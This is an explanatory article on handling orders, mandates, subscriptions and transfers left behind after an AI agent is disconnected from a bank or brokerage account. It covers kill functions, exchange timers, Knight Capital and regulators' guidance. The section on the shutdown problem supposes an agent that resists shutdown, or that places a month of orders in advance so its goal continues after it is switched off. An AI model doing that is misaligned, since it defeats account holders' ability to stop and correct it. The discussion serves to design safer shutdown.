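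| 6 | (f) Scheduled transfer | Friday 28 May | Find out whether the money is owed, then keep or cancel |

If the account holder wants to keep a stop-loss order but change its price, the broker's "replace" function is usually better than cancelling the order and placing a new one, which leaves the holding unprotected until the new order is in place.

The trial runs until 8 April but is worth cancelling on 1 April, because some merchants need at least a day's notice and the account holder may first have to recover the agent's password. The account holder should check for a charge on 8 April and again on 8 May.

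The account holder will probably keep the electricity mandate. If they want a different supplier, they should switch, pay the final bill and only then cancel the mandate.

The transfer has the latest deadline, which is Friday 28 May 2027 because Monday 31 May is a UK bank holiday. An account holder who waits until that Monday will be too late to stop £1,500 leaving the account on the morning of 1 June.

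## What should happen to them when an agent stops?

An account holder who spends the morning of 1 April reviewing all six items can decide each one on its merits. But many people will press "disconnect" and do nothing more, so whoever designs the button or the agent behind it has to choose what happens to each item when no further instruction comes.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to leave everything in place, which is what brokers appear to do now. Everything the account holder relies on keeps working, but the free trial (e) starts charging on 8 April and the buy order (a) stays open.

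Cancelling everything deals with both of those, but it also removes the stop order (b), which may be a holding's only protection. If the bank cancels the mandate (d), the electricity supplier keeps sending bills that nobody pays. If the £1,500 transfer (f) is the balance on the holiday cottage and the cottage hasn't flooded, cancelling the transfer could lose the booking.

Under a third policy, each item lapses unless the account holder renews it, much as Interactive Brokers cancels orders after 90 days without a login. One period doesn't suit every item. If everything lapsed 14 days after the disconnection, the trial would lapse on 14 April, six days after its first charge. Each item's deadline has to fall before its next execution, which is easy to arrange for a payment with a set date but impossible for a trading order that could fill at any moment. An account holder who spent April in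 hospital would also lose the stop order and miss the electricity payment.

The fourth policy is to freeze new activity and give the account holder a list of the agent's existing instructions. Ideally, the agent loses permission to create instructions but can still read and cancel them until the account holder has finished reviewing the list. If the account holder never opens the list, the result is the same as under the first policy.

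The table assumes that the account holder does nothing at all after the disconnection.

| Item | Leave everything | Cancel everything | Lapse unless renewed | Freeze and list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Buy order | May buy at £80 | Gone | Gone after the deadline | May buy at £80 |
| (b) Stop order | Still protects the holding | No protection | No protection after the deadline | Still protects the holding |
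| (c) Standing order | Saving continues | Saving stops | Saving stops at the deadline | Saving continues |
| (d) Direct debit | Supplier collects | Bills go unpaid | Bills go unpaid after the deadline | Supplier collects |
| (e) Free trial | £30 a month from 8 April | No charge | No charge, if the deadline is before 8 April | £30 a month from 8 April |
| (f) Scheduled transfer | £1,500 leaves on 1 June | Cottage balance unpaid | Cottage balance unpaid | £1,500 leaves on 1 June |

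Every column has at least one bad result. A combination does better. It freezes new activity, sends the account holder the list, and gives each item its own default, which takes effect only if the account holder hasn't answered by that item's deadline.

### Choosing the default for an item

Let q be the chance that the account holder doesn't want the item. Keeping it does harm only if it is unwanted, and cancelling it does harm only if it is wanted. So the default should be to cancel when

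q × (harm if kept) > (1 − q) × (harm if cancelled)

Rearranging gives the value of q above which to cancel: the harm if cancelled, divided by the sum of the two harms.

Here is the rule applied to the trial and the stop order, with invented numbers.

| | (e) Free trial | (b) Stop order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q, the chance that it is unwanted | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Harm if kept but unwanted | £170 | £100 |
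| Harm if cancelled but wanted | £10 | £400 |
| Expected harm of keeping | £153 | £30 |
| Expected harm of cancelling | £1 | £280 |
| Default | Cancel | Keep |
| Cancel if q is above | 0.06 | 0.8 |

The £170 is roughly what the subscription would cost before an average subscriber reviewed it, and the £10 is for the trouble of signing up again. The £100 covers buying the shares back after an unwanted sale.

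The £400 that the account holder would pay to keep the stop order's protection is harder to justify. In the simple price model used earlier for order (a), a share that has fallen to £85 is as likely to rise as to fall, so a stop order saves no money on average. It is valuable because it limits a loss the account holder couldn't afford, for instance if the shares are meant to pay a house deposit.

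The reason for the disconnection should change q. Someone who disconnects an agent to fix a faulty connection probably wants to keep almost everything. If the agent had been making strange trades, its stop order is suspect too. Raising q for (b) from 0.3 to 0.85 gives keeping the order an expected harm of £85, against £60 for cancelling it, so the default should change to cancelling. The service could ask account holders why they are disconnecting the agent.

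A broker can't easily estimate these numbers because it doesn't know what the order is for. The agent might know, and could record a suggested default when it creates the instruction. But an agent that is bad at judging what to buy may be just as bad at judging what to keep. For (f), the account holder has until 28 May to answer, so there is no need to guess in April, and a default that acted before the deadline would cut that time short.

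### Kill functions at trading firms

Article 12 of an EU regulation known as RTS 6 already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they connect to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The copy in the legal database Better Regulation, *Article 12 Kill functionality*, dates the current version from 3 January 2018. The UK has kept the same text.

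The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. If one of its five algorithms develops a fault, the firm can then cancel that algorithm's orders and leave the other four algorithms' protective orders in place, rather than having to cancel all its orders or none.

In answer to a firm's question, ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets regulator, said that in practice the rule doesn't oblige firms to connect their systems so that a single button can cancel all orders in every asset class. Somebody at a firm with separate controls therefore has to know how many there are and where to find them.

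Trading venues must also be able to suspend a member's access, including at the member's request, and to cancel the member's unexecuted orders on request, according to Better Regulation's copy of the venue rules. The rules list these abilities separately because a venue can suspend access without cancelling orders. A retail broker's disconnect button only does the equivalent of suspending access.

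These rules don't give individual account holders a right to a kill function, and they don't cover completed trades or payments. A broker could still copy the design. If it recorded which connection each order came through, it could offer one button to disconnect the agent and another to disconnect it and cancel its orders.

### Countdown timers at crypto exchanges

Some cryptocurrency exchanges offer a dead man's switch that works even if nobody notices that the agent has stopped. At Kraken, the agent sends a request with a timeout, which starts a countdown in the exchange's trading engine. Each new request resets the countdown, and if it reaches zero, the exchange cancels all the client's orders. Kraken's *cancel after* recommends a timeout of 60 seconds and a new request every 15 to 30 seconds.

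Suppose an agent renews every 20 seconds and then crashes.

| Time | What happens | When the exchange will cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The agent sends a 60-second timeout | 10:01:00 |
| 10:00:20 | It renews | 10:01:20 |
| 10:00:40 | It renews | 10:01:40 |
| 10:00:45 | It crashes | 10:01:40 |
| 10:01:40 | The exchange cancels every order in the account | The timer is now off |

The orders stay open for 55 seconds after the agent crashes. With these settings, the delay is always between 40 and 60 seconds, depending on when in the cycle the agent crashes. If the agent had instead lost its network connection from 10:00:45 to 10:01:15, its next renewal would have arrived in time and the orders would have stayed open. Kraken's *Dead man's switch*, the help page for its futures exchange, gives this tolerance of brief failures as the reason for the 60-second timeout. BitMEX, another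 crypto exchange, suggests nearly the same settings in *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout*.

Disconnecting the agent has the same effect as a crash, because the agent can no longer renew its open orders. The orders would be gone within a minute, even if the account holder knew nothing about them.

Like the cancel-everything policy, though, the timer cancels protective stops and orders that the account holder placed by hand in the same account. It also switches off after it fires and, according to Kraken's *Cancel All Orders After X*, stays off until the client sends another timeout, so it no longer protects an agent that restarts and trades without sending one.

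Hyperliquid, a crypto trading platform, has a similar tool with a daily limit. Chainstack's third-party guide, *hyperliquid exchange schedule cancel*, explains that the sender schedules a cancellation of all orders and keeps pushing the time back. After ten cancellations in a day, the tool stops working until midnight UTC. A sample message in Dwellir's *scheduleCancel payload*, also a third-party guide, sets the cancellation only 15 seconds ahead. With so short a delay, an agent on a poor connection could use up all ten cancellations by midday and trade without a timer for the rest of the day.

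Bank payments would need a much longer timer, because a standing order acts once a month and a minute's internet outage shouldn't stop the rent from being paid.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented failure to stop trading software involved new orders rather than orders already in place. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

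Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

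In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused an on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. On 1 August, when customers' orders arrived with that flag switched on, the eighth server ran the old feature. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and about $3.15 billion in short positions, and it lost more than $460 million.

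Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse because those servers then ran Power Peg as well.

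The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight should have disconnected first and investigated afterwards, and the same applies to an agent that is still placing bad orders. But a leftover stop order can safely wait while someone finds out what it is for.

Disconnecting wouldn't have undone the trades Knight had already made. Many of the unwanted shares had collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to any control that would block further orders.

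### What supervisors ask for

FINRA, which supervises US brokers under the SEC, added a section on AI agents to its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). The section, *GenAI*, lists risks including agents that act without human approval, exceed the user's intended authority or take so many steps that nobody can trace an outcome. FINRA writes that firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human oversight, how to track its actions and how to restrict its behaviour.

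None of those four suggestions deals with orders that remain open after an agent stops, though a firm that tracked every action would know which orders they were. They are also only suggestions, and Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a firm uses. In January 2026 a FINRA executive described six types of agent that firms were exploring, including ones that execute trades. By July, members of Congress were asking the SEC whether trading by agents was safe, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

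The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. The regulator expects firms to prepare for customers who use agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A firm should work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. A bank that knew which consents were in place would already have most of the list its customer needs after an agent is disconnected.

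The FCA says firms must show that they understand the controls their own systems need "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. In October, the FCA had already told firms to stress-test AI systems and keep fallback options. It also said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reported. If someone cancels an unwanted order just before it fills, the firm could reasonably count that as a near-miss.

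Some US banks set their own rules for agents in October without waiting for supervisors. JPMorgan Chase, Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Wells Fargo allows it at the customer's risk, treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and reserves the right to end an agent's access at any time.

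Someone other than the account holder may stop the agent. If an agent had used a customer's password to set up a standing order, the bank could block the agent's access overnight while the standing order continued. The customer might learn of the block only when the agent failed at its next task.

### Is a resting order part of the agent?

A related difficulty in AI safety research is the "shutdown problem", which is how to design an agent that neither resists the off switch nor tries to get someone to press it. An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, added a further condition: the agent should create other agents only if those also obey a shutdown command. Otherwise it could switch off when told to while a program it had started carried on the same work.

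An order waiting at a broker resembles such a program in some ways. The agent created it, it serves the agent's purpose, and it can spend £4,000 after the agent has stopped. An account holder who pressed the button to stop the buying would say the button hadn't worked. An agent that expected a shutdown and cared only about building up a holding could also use this as a loophole, placing a month's worth of orders beforehand and then switching off without protest.

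But an order can't plan, adapt or create further orders beyond those the sender attached to it. The broker controls it, and the account holder can cancel it at any time without the agent's cooperation. If shutdown had to undo everything an agent had started, it would also have to undo emails and signed contracts. Cancelling order (b) at shutdown would itself be a decision about the account holder's investments.

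The second argument is convincing on automatic cancellation, but an agent should still disclose its orders, because account holders can't cancel an order they don't know exists. It would be sensible to let an agent create a standing instruction only if the account holder can find and cancel it without the agent. A GTC order in the broker's list meets this condition, but the free trial doesn't if only the agent has access to the merchant's login and emails.

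*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposes that users should always be able to start a "graceful" shutdown, whether to stop the agent altogether or to remove one kind of access, such as its financial credentials. In its example of a task left half done, someone switches off an agent after it has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. The paper suggests that an agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message to the people it has already invited.

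For order (a), the fallback would be a cancellation request prepared in advance. The agent has to send it before losing access, so it needs a few more seconds of control. That is reasonable when the account holder is only switching to another agent. If someone has hijacked the agent, those seconds are dangerous, and the account holder should cut off access first and then cancel the orders personally. A broker's app would need to offer both options.

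### Measures taken beforehand

An agent can record each instruction before sending it, along with a unique code, the institution's name, the reason for the instruction and how to cancel it. This delays each action slightly and requires storage that outlasts the agent. Some respondents to a UK regulators' report on consumers and AI called for traceable logs of this kind, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). Such a log still omits any subscription that the agent didn't notice.

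Mandatory end dates would make most leftovers expire without any action. In the same price model as before, order (a) has about a 1% chance of filling within 30 days, compared with 13% within 90. But if every item had an end date, account holders would have to keep renewing the ones they still wanted, and anyone who forgot would lose a protective stop or miss a rent payment. End dates also don't help with an item that executes before its date, and many sign-up forms for direct debits and subscriptions have no field for one. Similarly, a short expiry date on an AP2 mandate can't end a subscription that the merchant has already started.

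A separate account or card limits the total loss and shows which payments and orders are the agent's. Coinbase gives agents an isolated sub-account in which the customer can cap both the total capital and the size of each trade, according to Finder's *What happens to your money*. However, money in the separate account sits idle, and the agent can't protect holdings elsewhere. The money in the account is also still at risk. Finder describes a crypto trading bot that mistakenly sent a stranger its entire holdings instead of a small tip, a loss of about a quarter of a million dollars according to the bot. An agent that knows the main account's details can also still enter them on a direct debit form.

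Requiring approval for anything recurring lets the account holder refuse it before it starts, when refusing costs nothing. An EU proposal of 11 November 2026, the Digital Fairness Act, would make a version of this a consumer right. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers could choose to confirm every contract an agent proposes, only those that meet criteria they set, or none. An account holder might, for example, choose to confirm any contract that renews. The proposal excludes financial services from this choice, so it would probably cover the subscription in (e) but not a standing order at a bank.

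Reviewing approval requests takes attention, and a person who gets ten a day soon stops reading them. Approval also doesn't catch later changes to something the account holder has already approved, such as a rise in the electricity bill. A one-off good-til-cancelled order isn't recurring, so it wouldn't need approval unless the account holder extended the requirement to anything that lasts beyond the day it's set up.

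The last measure is to rehearse the shutdown while little is at stake. The account holder has the agent place an order to buy one share far below the market price, set up a £1 standing order and start a free trial. They then disconnect the agent and try to find and cancel all three without its help. This takes perhaps an hour and shows whether the merchant's emails about the trial go to a mailbox the account holder can open. It won't reproduce a crash halfway through an order, or a bank that blocks the agent without notice.

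The rehearsal can also leave test data behind. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight Capital ran a weekend test of its recovery plans with made-up data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.
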